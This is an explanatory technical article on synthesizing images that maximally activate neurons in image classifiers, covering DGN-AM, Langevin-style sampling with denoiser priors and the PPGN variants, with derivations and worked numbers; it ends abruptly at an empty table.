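Nguyen and colleagues compared several generators as priors, all released by Dosovitskiy and Brox. The generators invert CaffeNet's conv3, conv5, fc6, and fc7 layers. They tuned the search settings separately for each generator and judged the images by eye. The conv3 and conv5 generators typically produced images of highly repeated fragments, much like those from the older pixel methods. The fc6 and fc7 generators produced much more coherent objects. Fc6 gave the best images, and the rest of the DGN-AM experiments use it.

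The result is surprising at first, because reconstructions from lower layers are more accurate. But a reconstruction starts from a code computed from a real photograph, so the parts of the code already fit together, whereas activation maximization has to compose the whole code from scratch.

Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations, which are compatible with each other:

- **Local features.** Each unit in a convolutional layer responds only to a limited region of the image. A search over these units has to adjust every region separately, and nothing in the code settles whether the picture contains one robin or four. Fc6 units take input from the whole image, so the code can represent the number, position, and size of the objects, and all the pixels then follow from that.
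- **Size of the space.** Convolutional codes have many more dimensions, which may make it harder to find a code that gives a realistic image. Conv5 has 43,264 units, more than ten times as many as fc6.

The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the layers with local units are also the larger ones. Neither explains why fc6 works better than fc7, since those layers are the same size and both take input from the whole image. Fc6 is one layer closer to the pixels and may retain more visual detail.

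Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli*, later compared generators by how strongly their images activated units instead of by how the images looked. They wanted a method for finding images that excite neurons in the monkey visual cortex, where no gradient is available. They combined the same family of generators with a genetic algorithm, which keeps, mixes, and mutates the codes that score best, and tested the method on units in artificial networks. The tests covered generators for all eight CaffeNet layers and a search over raw pixels.

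The generators for conv4 and above worked about equally well and generally reached higher activations than those for the early layers, but the conv3 and fc8 generators did worse than those for neighboring layers. Xiao and Kreiman suggest that fc8 values are too specific to the classification task to support a good general model of images. Raw pixels did poorly for most target layers, but almost every option, including raw pixels, worked equally well for conv2 units, which respond to simple local patterns.

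On this measure, fc6 has no special advantage, since a conv5 generator excites units about as strongly. The advantage Nguyen and colleagues saw was that fc6 images look more coherent, which fits their finding that images with higher activation aren't necessarily more recognizable. The results are also some evidence against the idea that large codes are hard to search, since the genetic algorithm found images that strongly excite units using conv4 codes, which are much larger than fc6 codes. Large codes may still make realistic images harder to find, which is what Nguyen and colleagues proposed.

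### Exciting two units at once

The same search can target two units. The simplest way is to maximize the sum of their activations, but Nguyen and colleagues found that one unit then often dominates. In their example, if the "bell pepper" unit is easier to activate than the "candle" unit, the search can raise the sum by improving the pepper alone, and the final image shows a bell pepper with no candles.

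Their solution, which they describe in the *Supplementary materials for Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, is a penalty on the difference between the two activations:

$$\hat{h} = \arg\max_h \left( a_1 + a_2 - \lambda \lVert h \rVert - \gamma\,\lvert a_1 - a_2 \rvert \right)$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two units' values on $G(h)$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the balancing. Suppose that the first unit is ahead, so $a_1 > a_2$. Leaving out the $\lambda$ term, the search then follows

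$$(1-\gamma)\frac{\partial a_1}{\partial h} + (1+\gamma)\frac{\partial a_2}{\partial h}$$

The unit with the lower activation gets more weight than the other. If $\gamma$ is greater than 1, the search lowers the higher activation until the two are equal.

Most of the published examples combine some other class with the brambling, a small finch, or with candles:

| Units | Resulting image |
|---|---|
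| Goldfish and brambling | A red brambling |
| Spider monkey and brambling | A yellow spider monkey |
| Gazelle and brambling | A brambling with gazelle horns |
| Scuba diver and brambling | A brambling underwater |
| Dining table and brambling | A brambling sitting on a dining table |
| Apron and brambling | An apron with a brambling printed on it |
| American lobster and candles | People eating lobster from a plate |
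| Prison and candles | A prison seen from outside at night |

In some of these images, one object takes on the color or a body part of another, while in others the two objects appear together in a plausible scene. Nguyen and colleagues present the technique partly as a way of making art and let readers judge the artistic merit of the images.

They also suggest that the technique can reveal new facets of a unit. The lobster image shows a dinner rather than a lobster on fire, and about 30 different images activate the same "brambling" unit. This seems reasonable for the lobster dinner, a scene the training photographs could well contain. It is less convincing for the horned brambling, which shows that the unit can stay active when a brambling has horns, but not that the unit learned to detect horned birds. The choice of the second unit also determines which facets appear, so the technique can't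 list a unit's facets unless the user already has some idea of what to look for.

### Different starts, similar images

The main limitation of DGN-AM is that it returns much the same image each time. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of the unit for "cardoon", a thistle-like plant. Runs from different random codes all produced a close-up of a single plant against a green background, with small variations such as the number of flowers (two or three) or a slightly different angle. Randomly chosen training photographs of cardoons vary considerably more.

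The synthetic images closely resemble the nine training photographs that most activate the cardoon unit, in type and in how little they vary. The same was true of other classes, such as fire engines. The 2016 paper had already shown, for several units, the nine most activating validation photographs next to nine synthetic images. Nguyen and colleagues describe the two sets as qualitatively similar in their 2019 survey. These comparisons were made by eye, without measuring how similar the sets are.

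This outcome is not surprising, since the objective rewards only a high activation, not variety. If close-ups excite the unit more than fields of cardoons do, the gradient leads toward close-ups from most starting points. *Feature Visualization* similarly describes activation maximization in general as usually giving "just one extremely positive example". The generator made the images more realistic but did not change this tendency.

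Tests with the genetic algorithm support this picture. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, repeated their search with the fc6 generator from ten random starting sets for each unit. The final activations varied by less than 10%, and the images were similar but not identical. For units in fc6 and fc8, the image generated from the midpoint between two runs' final codes excited the unit less than either run's final image. The runs had therefore reached separate peaks, or at least different parts of a curved region, despite producing similar images.

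A synthetic image can show the same kind of thing as the photographs that most excite a unit, yet excite the unit far more strongly than any of them. For the "goldfish" unit in CaffeNet, the highest activation from more than 1.4 million ImageNet photographs was 40.55, while the genetic algorithm's image reached 72.42.

Running the search longer doesn't add variety either. Nguyen and colleagues found that DGN-AM still gave the same image after many steps at a constant step size.

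## Treating the search as sampling: the Langevin update and the denoising autoencoder

DGN-AM returns nearly the same image on every run partly because it searches for a maximum. For PPGN, Nguyen and colleagues instead defined a probability distribution over the images of a class and tried to draw samples from it. Samples for the cardoon class should then include both close-ups and whole fields, each in proportion to its probability.

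### The three-term update

Let $x$ be an image and $y$ a class label. The joint probability of the two splits into a model of images and a classifier:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y|x)$$

The first factor is the image prior, which is high for anything that looks like a photograph, whatever its subject. Nguyen and colleagues read the formula as a "product of experts", a product of several models that is high only where every factor is high. The product is therefore low for a fooling image, which has a $p(y|x)$ close to one but a tiny $p(x)$, and for a sharp photograph of the wrong animal, which has a high $p(x)$ but a low $p(y|x)$.

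Now fix the label at a chosen class $y_c$. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(x|y_c) = \frac{p(x)\,p(y_c|x)}{p(y_c)}$$

The denominator doesn't depend on the image, so it disappears from the gradient of the logarithm:

$$\nabla \log p(x|y_c) = \nabla \log p(x) + \nabla \log p(y_c|x)$$

The constant that makes $p(x)$ add up to one over all images disappears in the same way, which is convenient because nobody can compute it. The first term on the right is the score of the prior, the direction in which an image becomes more probable as an image. The sampler takes a step along both gradients and adds random noise. With a separate weight for each part, the update is

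$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \varepsilon_1 \frac{\partial \log p(x_t)}{\partial x_t} + \varepsilon_2 \frac{\partial \log p(y_c|x_t)}{\partial x_t} + N(0, \varepsilon_3^2)$$

where $N(0, \varepsilon_3^2)$ stands for an independent Gaussian random number, with standard deviation $\varepsilon_3$, added to every entry of $x$.

The $\varepsilon_1$ term moves the image toward a realistic picture of any class. The $\varepsilon_2$ term moves it toward pictures that the classifier assigns to $y_c$ with more confidence. The $\varepsilon_3$ term shifts it at random, so the search can move from one kind of cardoon picture to another.

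The class $y$ stays fixed for the whole run. A sampler for the full joint distribution would also change $y$, but Nguyen and colleagues argue that small steps work poorly for this. Labels are categorical, so a wide region of almost zero probability separates the images of one class from those of another.

### From Metropolis-Hastings to a sampler that accepts every step

The update belongs to a family of methods known as Markov chain Monte Carlo. They draw samples by a random walk in which each position depends only on the one before it. Metropolis-Hastings is the basic version:

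1. From the current image $x$, propose $x' = x + N(0, \varepsilon_3^2)$.
2. Compute the ratio $\alpha = p(x')/p(x)$.
3. If $\alpha$ is at least one, move to $x'$. Otherwise move with probability $\alpha$, and stay at $x$ if the move fails.

The walk always accepts a more probable image, and it accepts an image half as probable as the current one 50% of the time. Over a long enough run, it spends time in each region in proportion to the region's probability. But its steps are small and unrelated to one another, so it explores slowly, and it needs the ratio of the two images' probabilities to decide whether to accept a step.

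The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, or MALA, deals with the slowness by proposing steps that lean uphill:

$$x' = x + \frac{\varepsilon_3^2}{2}\nabla \log p(x) + N(0, \varepsilon_3^2)$$

The weight on the gradient and the size of the noise are tied together here. (A summary table in the supplementary materials for *Plug & Play Generative Networks* prints the standard deviation where the variance should be, which looks like a slip.) Because of the lean, a step from $x$ to $x'$ is no longer as likely as the step back, and the accept rule has to correct for this. Nguyen and colleagues leave the corrected ratio as an unspecified function, but *Non-Log-Concave and Nonsmooth Sampling via Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms* (2023) gives it in full:

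$$\alpha = \frac{p(x')\,q(x|x')}{p(x)\,q(x'|x)}$$

Here $q(x'|x)$ is the density of proposing $x'$ from $x$, a Gaussian centered on the point reached by taking a gradient step uphill from $x$. MALA still needs the ratio $p(x')/p(x)$, which a model that supplies only the gradient of $\log p(x)$ doesn't give directly.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore dropped the accept step and kept every proposal. They argue that $\alpha$ approaches one as the steps shrink, so a sampler with small steps would reject few proposals anyway. They call the result MALA-approx. When its weights are still tied, the same procedure is known in the sampling literature as the unadjusted Langevin algorithm.

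Nguyen and colleagues took the idea from *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Welling and Teh), which introduced a method for fitting statistical models to large data sets. The method estimates each gradient from a random subset of the data and also skips the accept step. It still converges to the right distribution because its step size shrinks toward zero. *Consistency and Fluctuations For Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Teh, Thiery and Vollmer, 2016) provided a rigorous framework for analyzing it. PPGN keeps the weights in its update constant, so this guarantee doesn't apply. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the bias and say that, in their experience, the samples are reasonable even at moderate step sizes.

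### What the missing accept step costs

At any fixed step size, the unadjusted chain settles on a slightly wrong distribution, even with exact gradients and unlimited time. Wibisono (2018), in *Sampling as optimization in the space of measures*, worked out the error exactly for a Gaussian target. In one dimension, for a target with variance $s^2$, the samples end up with variance

$$\frac{s^2}{1 - \varepsilon_3^2/(4s^2)}$$

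For a target variance of 4, the formula gives:

| Noise variance per step, $\varepsilon_3^2$ | Variance of the samples |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.05 |
| 2 | 4.57 |
| 8 | 8 |
| 16 or more | No limit, because the chain spreads out forever |

The samples are always too spread out, slightly for small steps and badly for large ones. The last row illustrates a general result. *Log-concave sampling* (2018) credits Roberts and Tweedie with showing in 1996 that an unadjusted chain with a badly chosen step may have no stationary distribution. An accept step would prevent both problems.

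*Convergence of Unadjusted Langevin in High Dimensions* (2024) reports that, in existing analyses, the step size has to shrink in inverse proportion to the dimension to keep the overall error bounded. Other things being equal, that would allow steps about 38 times as large for a 4,096-number code as for a 154,587-number image, which is one argument for sampling codes. The paper also finds that the step may not need to be so small when the quantity of interest depends on only a few dimensions at a time. It is unclear how much this helps with images, since whether an image looks like a cardoon depends on many of its numbers jointly.

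### What separate weights do to the target

In MALA, one number sets both the step and the noise. The PPGN update has three independent numbers, and the choice affects which distribution the chain samples. Let $a$ be the number that multiplies the prior's score and $b$ the number that multiplies the class gradient. Then

$$a\nabla \log p(x) + b\nabla \log p(y_c|x) = \frac{\varepsilon_3^2}{2}\,\nabla \log\left[p(x)^{2a/\varepsilon_3^2}\; p(y_c|x)^{2b/\varepsilon_3^2}\right]$$

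The right-hand side is an ordinary Langevin step for the distribution in brackets. For small steps and a long run, the chain therefore samples from

$$\pi(x) \propto p(x)^{2a/\varepsilon_3^2}\; p(y_c|x)^{2b/\varepsilon_3^2}$$

The chain targets $p(x|y_c)$ only when both exponents equal one, which requires $a = b = \varepsilon_3^2/2$. Multiplying $a$ and $b$ by four and doubling $\varepsilon_3$ makes the steps larger without changing the exponents.

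Larger exponents concentrate the samples. If two images are equally realistic, but the classifier assigns one to the class with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.5, the first is 1.8 times as likely to be sampled when the class exponent is one. When the exponent is ten, it is about 357 times as likely, and the chain rarely produces images whose classification is even slightly uncertain. The prior's exponent works similarly. Raising a Gaussian prior to the fourth power halves its standard deviation, so the samples cluster around the most typical image.

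Nguyen and colleagues give two reasons for separating the weight on the gradients from the noise. The first is that it amounts to changing the temperature, a single number that sharpens or flattens the whole distribution. This is right only when $a$ and $b$ are equal, because unequal values also change the balance between realism and class. The second is that separate values for $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ worked better in practice. In all their PPGN versions, $\varepsilon_2$ was 100,000 times $\varepsilon_1$.

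Their second reason is that stochastic gradients add their own noise, which breaks the link between step size and noise. This reason holds for Welling and Teh's method, where each gradient is computed from a random subset of data. It is hard to apply to the image search, where the networks are frozen and the gradient isn't computed from a subset of data.

Setting the step and the noise separately is nevertheless common. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) did so in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, which used Langevin sampling to train image models. They explain that with the correct ratio, any step large enough to be useful comes with enough noise to overwhelm the gradient. They gave the score a weight of 1 and the noise a standard deviation of 0.01, which makes the exponent in the formula above 20,000. They concede that this is no longer a valid Markov chain Monte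 Carlo sampler, but report that most of the recent work on large models of this type did the same and got good results. A chain with such an exponent behaves much like gradient ascent with a little noise. Real chains also run for a limited number of steps, so the images depend on where the chain started as well as on $\pi(x)$.

### Earlier methods as special cases

The three weights can also describe older forms of activation maximization. Unconstrained ascent is $(\varepsilon_1, \varepsilon_2, \varepsilon_3) = (0, 1, 0)$. This is equivalent to using a prior under which every image is equally likely, since the score of such a prior is zero everywhere. The 2014 explanation of fooling images can therefore be written as a formula.

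L2 decay is $(\lambda, 1, 0)$ with a Gaussian prior centered on the average image. If the prior has variance $s^2$ and $x$ measures the difference from the average image, then

$$\log p(x) = -\frac{\lVert x \rVert^2}{2s^2} + \text{constant}, \qquad \nabla \log p(x) = -\frac{x}{s^2}$$

Absorbing $s^2$ into the weight gives the familiar rule

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,x_t + \frac{\partial \log p(y_c|x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

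A hand-designed penalty $R(x)$, such as total variation, corresponds to a prior proportional to $e^{-R(x)}$. Jitter has no such formula, so Nguyen and colleagues write it as a general operation on the image that replaces the prior step.

DGN-AM fits the same scheme when the search is over codes $h$ instead of images $x$. The generator maps each code to exactly one image, so the model simplifies to $p(h, y) = p(h)\,p(y|h)$. The update keeps its form with $h$ in place of $x$, and the class gradient passes back through both $C$ and $G$. DGN-AM's shrinkage of the code then corresponds to a Gaussian prior centered on zero, again $(\lambda, 1, 0)$. The triple does not include the clipping to $[0, 3\sigma]$.

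All of these methods have $\varepsilon_3 = 0$. As the noise goes to zero, both exponents in $\pi(x)$ grow without limit, and the distribution concentrates at its highest points. Without noise, the images vary only with the starting point, and changing it had produced little variety.

The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues swaps the first two weights from the PPGN paper, so that $\varepsilon_1$ belongs to the unit and $\varepsilon_2$ to the prior. In the survey's notation, ascent without a prior is $(1, 0, 0)$ and L2 decay is $(1, \lambda, 0)$. The survey lists DGN-AM as $(1, 1, 0)$, whereas swapping the PPGN paper's numbers would give $(1, \lambda, 0)$. The difference is probably only whether the decay constant is included in the weight or in the prior.

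### Logit, softmax, or log-softmax

The update calls for the gradient of $\log p(y_c|x)$. An image classifier learns to output $p(y|x)$ through its softmax, so the matching quantity is the log of the softmax probability. Most earlier work, including DGN-AM, had used the logit instead. Write $a_i$ for the logits and $s_i$ for the probabilities, with $i$ the chosen class:

| Quantity | Gradient | Strength during a search |
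|---|---|---|
| Logit | $\dfrac{\partial a_i}{\partial x}$ | Doesn't depend on the other classes or on the probability |
| Softmax | $s_i\left(\dfrac{\partial a_i}{\partial x} - \sum_j s_j\dfrac{\partial a_j}{\partial x}\right)$ | Very weak when $s_i$ is near zero or one |
| Log-softmax | $\dfrac{\partial a_i}{\partial x} - \sum_j s_j\dfrac{\partial a_j}{\partial x}$ | Strong when $s_i$ is near zero, weak when it is near one |

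The extra factor $s_i$ in the softmax gradient stalls a search at the start, and it also changes the distribution that a sampler targets. With both weights set to $\varepsilon_3^2/2$, a sampler using the softmax gradient targets $p(x)\,e^{s_i}$. The class hardly affects this distribution, since $e^{s_i}$ only varies between 1 and about 2.7. With the log-softmax gradient, the target is $p(x)\,s_i$, which is the intended distribution up to a constant.

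The log-softmax gradient also shrinks toward zero once the classifier is confident. The prior and the noise then move the image, and the class term acts again only if the classifier's confidence drops. A logit gradient doesn't shrink in this way, so it can keep exaggerating the features of the class.

The logit has a probabilistic reading too. Grathwohl and colleagues treat the logit as the logarithm of the joint probability $p(x, y)$, up to a constant. Since

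$$a_i = \log s_i + \log \sum_j e^{a_j}$$

the logit gradient equals the log-softmax gradient plus the gradient of a second term, which under this reading is a model of $\log p(x)$ hidden in the classifier. A sampler that combines logits with a separate image prior therefore has two priors.

In an ordinary classifier, the hidden prior is arbitrary because adding the same number to all of an image's logits doesn't change the class probabilities. That number can differ from image to image without affecting the training loss. Grathwohl and colleagues had to train the hidden prior explicitly to make it useful, and CaffeNet had no such training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their network classified 92.9% of images correctly, against 95.8% for a standard classifier. Its samples had an Inception score (a common measure of quality and variety) of 8.76, compared with 8.59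 for a generative adversarial network of the time.

The practical evidence for log-softmax is mixed. Nguyen and colleagues found that it worked well and recommend it for future activation maximization. But the 2017 article *Feature Visualization* reports that logits gave better-looking images than probabilities, and that a reformulation equivalent to log-softmax seemed no better than the raw probabilities. That reformulation should have helped if the vanishing factor were the only cause of the softmax's poor results. The article also suggests that the easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to make the other classes unlikely, without adding much of the class itself. It says that a strong generative prior fixes the problem, whatever its cause, and makes probabilities a principled target. The two accounts therefore agree for PPGN, which has a strong prior, but the logit may still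 be the better choice for searches in pixel space with weak priors.

Hidden units are harder because training a classifier doesn't turn their values into probabilities. The 2019 survey applies a softmax across the unit's whole layer and, as a convention, treats the result as $p(y|x)$. This favors images that excite one unit more than the others in its layer, which helps tell units apart.

### How a denoiser supplies the score

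The remaining piece is $\nabla \log p(x)$. Nguyen and colleagues get it from a denoising autoencoder, using a result that Alain and Bengio (2012) proved in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*. Train a network $R$ to restore inputs to which someone has added Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, with squared error as the loss. Given enough capacity and data,

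$$\frac{R(x) - x}{\sigma^2} \to \nabla \log p(x) \quad \text{as } \sigma \to 0$$

The displacement that the denoiser applies to an input, divided by the noise variance, is thus an estimate of the score. This is surprising at first, because nothing in the training mentions probabilities. It follows from the same property of squared error that blurred Dosovitskiy and Brox's early reconstructions. The best output is an average, here of all the clean inputs that could have produced the noisy one:

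$$R(\tilde{x}) = \mathbb{E}[x \mid \tilde{x}]$$

More of these clean inputs lie on the side where data are dense, so the average shifts that way. To get the exact relation, let $p_\sigma$ be the density of the noisy inputs, which is $p$ blurred by the noise:

$$p_\sigma(\tilde{x}) = \int p(x)\, N(\tilde{x};\, x, \sigma^2)\, dx$$

Differentiating the Gaussian inside the integral brings down a factor $(x - \tilde{x})/\sigma^2$. Dividing by $p_\sigma(\tilde{x})$ turns the integral into an average over the possible clean inputs:

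$$\nabla \log p_\sigma(\tilde{x}) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x \mid \tilde{x}] - \tilde{x}}{\sigma^2} = \frac{R(\tilde{x}) - \tilde{x}}{\sigma^2}$$

An ideal denoiser therefore gives the exact score of the blurred distribution at any noise level, and the blur disappears as $\sigma$ goes to zero. *Generalized Denoising Auto-Encoders as Generative Models* (2013) traces the connection to Pascal Vincent's 2011 work, which covered some denoisers of a particular form. Alain and Bengio extended it to denoisers in general.

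A one-dimensional Gaussian makes a good check. Let the clean data have mean 0 and variance 4, so the true score is $-x/4 = -0.25x$. Add noise of variance 0.25. The noisy inputs have variance 4.25, and the best denoiser multiplies its input by $4/4.25 \approx 0.941$. Then

$$\frac{R(x) - x}{\sigma^2} = \frac{0.941x - x}{0.25} \approx -0.235x$$

The estimate equals $-x/4.25$, the score of the blurred data, and is about 6% too weak. With a noise variance of 0.01, it would be $-0.249x$. For Gaussian data centered on zero, as in this example, the ideal denoiser acts like L2 decay, shrinking its input by a fixed percentage. A denoiser trained on real codes can do more, because its correction to one entry can depend on all the others. DGN-AM's clipping and shrinkage rules couldn't do this.

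The theorem assumes an ideal denoiser, and Alain and Bengio discuss several ways a real one falls short. For example, a trained network's displacement $R(x) - x$ need not be the gradient of any function, and then no density has exactly that score. In their one-hidden-layer networks, the displacement would be a gradient only if the encoder and decoder shared weights, but the networks worked much better without sharing. They concluded that the exact form matters little as long as the network is flexible enough.

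The noise level involves a harder trade-off. Too much noise makes the denoiser learn a blurred distribution, but with too little it isn't trained on inputs far from the data, so its corrections there can be wrong or even point to places with no data. In one example, with data arranged along a spiral, a badly trained denoiser made wrong corrections away from the spiral. This matters for activation maximization because the class gradient keeps pushing the search away from the data.

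A denoiser's reconstruction error is also a poor guide to how plausible an input is. The denoiser changes an input little at the peaks of the density, but also in the valleys between them, where the pulls toward two peaks cancel. It could return a code halfway between two kinds of cardoon picture almost unchanged, even though that code is improbable.

Alain and Bengio also showed that a denoiser can support an accept step after all. The difference in log probability between two points is the sum of the score along a path from one to the other, so they evaluated the denoiser at evenly spaced points on a straight line and averaged:

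$$\log p(x') - \log p(x) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\frac{R(x_i) - x_i}{\sigma^2}\right]^\top (x' - x)$$

They used this in a Metropolis-Hastings sampler with plain random proposals, on artificial data concentrated along a curve in ten dimensions. The samples looked much like the data with a little noise added. Ten dimensions is far fewer than 4,096, and each proposal needs $n$ extra passes through the denoiser. Still, PPGN could have included an approximate accept step, so dropping it was partly a choice to keep the method simple.

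With the denoiser in place of the score, the update for codes becomes

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \varepsilon_1\left(R(h_t) - h_t\right) + \varepsilon_2 \frac{\partial \log p(y_c|G(h_t))}{\partial h_t} + N(0, \varepsilon_3^2)$$

The coefficient $\varepsilon_1$ includes the factor $1/\sigma^2$, so the weight on the prior's score is $a = \varepsilon_1\sigma^2$. This is the value of $a$ to use in the exponent $2a/\varepsilon_3^2$. At the same $\varepsilon_1$, two denoisers trained with different amounts of noise therefore give the prior different strengths.

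## The five plug-and-play variants and where their diversity came from

The update rule does not specify what the denoiser should work on or how to train it. Nguyen and colleagues tried five versions of the method and compared them by eye, using long chains for the classes "planetarium" and "kite" (the bird). They ran every comparison once starting from a photograph and once starting from random values, and reached the same conclusions both times.

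| Model | Searches over | Prior step | $\varepsilon_1$ | $\varepsilon_2$ | $\varepsilon_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPGN-x | Pixels | Denoiser for images | 1 | 10⁵ | 25.6 |
| DGN-AM, rerun as a chain | fc6 codes | None | 0 | 1 | 10⁻¹⁷ |
| PPGN-h | fc6 codes | Denoiser for codes | 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 10⁻⁵ |
| Joint PPGN-h | fc6 codes | $G$ followed by $E$, trained with noise | 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 1, plus noise on the image and pool5 |
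| Noiseless Joint PPGN-h | fc6 codes | $G$ followed by $E$, trained without noise | 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 10⁻¹⁷ |

### Denoisers for pixels and for codes

PPGN-x applies the update directly to pixels. Its denoiser is a small convolutional network that reduces an image to conv1 features and rebuilds it through three up-convolutional layers. According to the supplementary materials for *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, the denoiser trained best with noise of standard deviation 25.6 on each pixel value, and the sampling chain adds the same amount of noise at every step.

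The images became blurrier as the chain ran, and hundreds of steps changed them only slightly. The blur probably comes from the squared-error training, because the chain repeats the denoiser's averaging at every step. The slow change was less surprising, since earlier work had found that chains mix faster in a network's higher layers than in pixels.

PPGN-x is nevertheless one of the versions closest to the theory. Its settings give the prior an exponent of 2 and the class probability an exponent of about 305 in the formula for the distribution that the chain samples from. Exact sampling would have an exponent of 1 for both.

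DGN-AM, rerun as a long chain, served as the baseline. Its images were better than those of PPGN-x, but they still hardly varied.

PPGN-h adds a prior on the code, learned by a denoiser. The denoiser is a fully connected network with layers of 4,096, 2,048, 1,024, 500, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 units, so it compresses each code to 500 numbers. Nguyen and colleagues trained it for 100,000 batches on fc6 codes with added noise of standard deviation 1, about 10% of the mean fc6 activation, and found that larger networks did no better.

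The chain mixed faster than PPGN-x's, but the samples looked much like those from DGN-AM. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the denoiser had learned a poor model of fc6 codes, because modeling a distribution over 4,096 numbers with no other constraints is hard.

The sampler settings in Plug and Play Generative Networks may also have limited diversity. The paper reduced $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_3$ together from 1 to 10⁻⁵, describing this as a way to trade faster mixing for more stable samples. But the prior's exponent depends on $\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_3^2$, so it rises from 2 to 200,000, and the class exponent rises from 2 to 20 billion. A chain with such exponents concentrates on a few peaks however good its denoiser is.

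### The generator and encoder as a denoiser

The next idea was to replace the separate denoiser with two networks that DGN-AM already had. A code can go through $G$ to become an image, and the image can go through $E$ to become a code again. The prior step is then

$$\varepsilon_1\left(E(G(h)) - h\right)$$

If $h$ is the code of a photograph, $G$ has learned to turn it back into something close to that photograph, so $E$ should compute roughly the same code from the result, and the displacement should be small. If $h$ is a code that no photograph would produce, $G$ still tends to produce a fairly natural image, and $E$ computes the fc6 values of that image. The displacement therefore points from an implausible code toward a more plausible one, as a denoiser's correction would.

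The released program computes the prior step this way. *最强生成模型PPGN代码开放* (CreateAMind, 2018), a Chinese-language introduction to the code, reproduces a comment that gives the step as $E(G(h)) - h$. The PPGN paper writes the same operation with the two networks in the opposite order, as $G(E(\cdot))$.

Alain and Bengio's theorem doesn't cover this pair of networks, because nobody had trained $G$ on noisy codes or penalized it for failing to reproduce them. Dosovitskiy and Brox's reconstruction errors show that the round trip is also inexact for real photographs, so part of the displacement is not evidence that a code is implausible.

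Joint PPGN-h is an attempt to meet the theorem's conditions. Nguyen and colleagues retrained $G$ with noise added to the fc6 code, the pool5 features and the image, at standard deviations of 1, 4 and 1 respectively. They also added a loss on the difference between the original and reconstructed fc6 codes, giving $G$ four losses instead of three. $E$ remained frozen. More noise made training unstable, and leaving the noise off the image made no visible improvement.

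During sampling, they added the same three amounts of noise. This chain mixed substantially faster than DGN-AM and PPGN-h and gave better images. The noise on the code is large here, about a tenth of a typical code value at every step, so random exploration could well explain some of the faster mixing.

With four losses and three kinds of noise, it was hard to tell which parts mattered, so Nguyen and colleagues removed them one at a time. No other noise setting gave better reconstructions than Joint PPGN-h did. Their comparison of losses favored the original three, so the experiments led back to the kind of generator DGN-AM had used all along. Combined with the $E(G(h))$ prior step, it became Noiseless Joint PPGN-h, which made the best images and supplied the main results. It mixed slightly more slowly than Joint PPGN-h but substantially faster than DGN-AM. (Two captions in the supplement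 swap the names of the two joint models.)

*Plug and Play Generative Networks* also tries the round trip on pixels, encoding an image with $E$ and decoding it with $G$. This variant, Joint PPGN-x, did better than PPGN-x and worse than Joint PPGN-h, but the paper does not include its images.

### How much noise the generator tolerates

A prior built from $G$ and $E$ is useful only if decoding a damaged code with $G$ and re-encoding the image with $E$ can repair the code. Nguyen and colleagues tested the decoding step by adding Gaussian noise to the codes of real images, with a standard deviation of 1%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the mean fc6 activation, and decoding the results. The images held up well up to about the 20% level, although training had included no noise.

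They offer three possible reasons: $G$ and $E$ were not trained together, fc6 encodes global properties instead of local details, and the adversarial loss may push many different codes toward the same realistic images. Wang and Ponce's later measurements suggest a fourth, which is that random noise puts roughly 93% of its squared length into the many directions that hardly affect the picture.

If that is the main reason, the test is weak evidence of whether the prior can repair distortion caused by the class gradient. This gradient passes through $G$, so it pushes the code mainly along the few directions that change the image. A code distorted this way may be much harder to restore than one with random noise of the same size.

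### The noise disappears in rounding

In the probabilistic account, noise moves the chain between kinds of image. In the best model, the noise scale $\varepsilon_3$ is 10⁻¹⁷. Nguyen and colleagues say that a proper sampling procedure needs some noise, but that "infinitesimally small noise produces better and more diverse images". A short calculation shows that noise of this size has no practical effect.

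A noise level of 1 is about 10% of the mean fc6 activation, so an ordinary code value is around 10. Caffe, the software they used, normally computes in single precision, which stores about seven significant decimal digits. Between 8 and 16, neighboring single-precision numbers are $2^{-20}$ apart, or about $9.5 \times 10^{-7}$. The computer rounds each sum to the nearest available number, so an addition has to exceed half this gap to change anything:

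$$\frac{4.8 \times 10^{-7}}{10^{-17}} = 4.8 \times 10^{10}$$

A random draw would have to land 48 billion standard deviations from zero to change the stored value. Even in double precision, where half the gap between adjacent representable numbers near 10 is about $9 \times 10^{-16}$, it would have to land 89 standard deviations from zero.

The noise can change only code entries below about $2 \times 10^{-10}$, including entries that are exactly zero. But the first layer of $G$ computes weighted sums of all 4,096 entries, and rounding removes a contribution of $10^{-17}$ from any sum of ordinary size. Even without rounding, 200 steps of this noise would move an entry by only about $1.4 \times 10^{-16}$.

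The formula for the target distribution leads to the same conclusion. The class exponent is

$$\frac{2\varepsilon_2}{\varepsilon_3^2} = \frac{2}{10^{-34}} = 2 \times 10^{34}$$

This distribution has in effect collapsed onto its highest points. If two codes differ in class probability by one part in a billion and are otherwise equal, its density is $e^{2 \times 10^{25}}$ times as high at the one with the higher class probability.

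The noise-level experiments are mostly consistent with this. Nguyen and colleagues ran planetarium chains with $\varepsilon_3$ at 10⁻¹, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁹, 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻¹⁷, and preferred the images from the smallest value. More noise often made the images worse without making the chain mix faster. But 10⁻⁹ is also far below the rounding limit for ordinary code values, so the last three settings should behave almost identically, and any difference they saw among them probably came from chance.

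### What still moves the chain

Noiseless Joint PPGN-h has no effective noise, so it is gradient ascent with a learned correction at each step. Its starting code determines the whole chain, apart from small numerical differences between runs. The variety in its samples must therefore come from the prior step and the starting code.

The tests on $\varepsilon_1$ point to the prior step. Nguyen and colleagues started planetarium chains from the code of a real image and changed only this weight:

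| $\varepsilon_1$ | Result |
|---|---|
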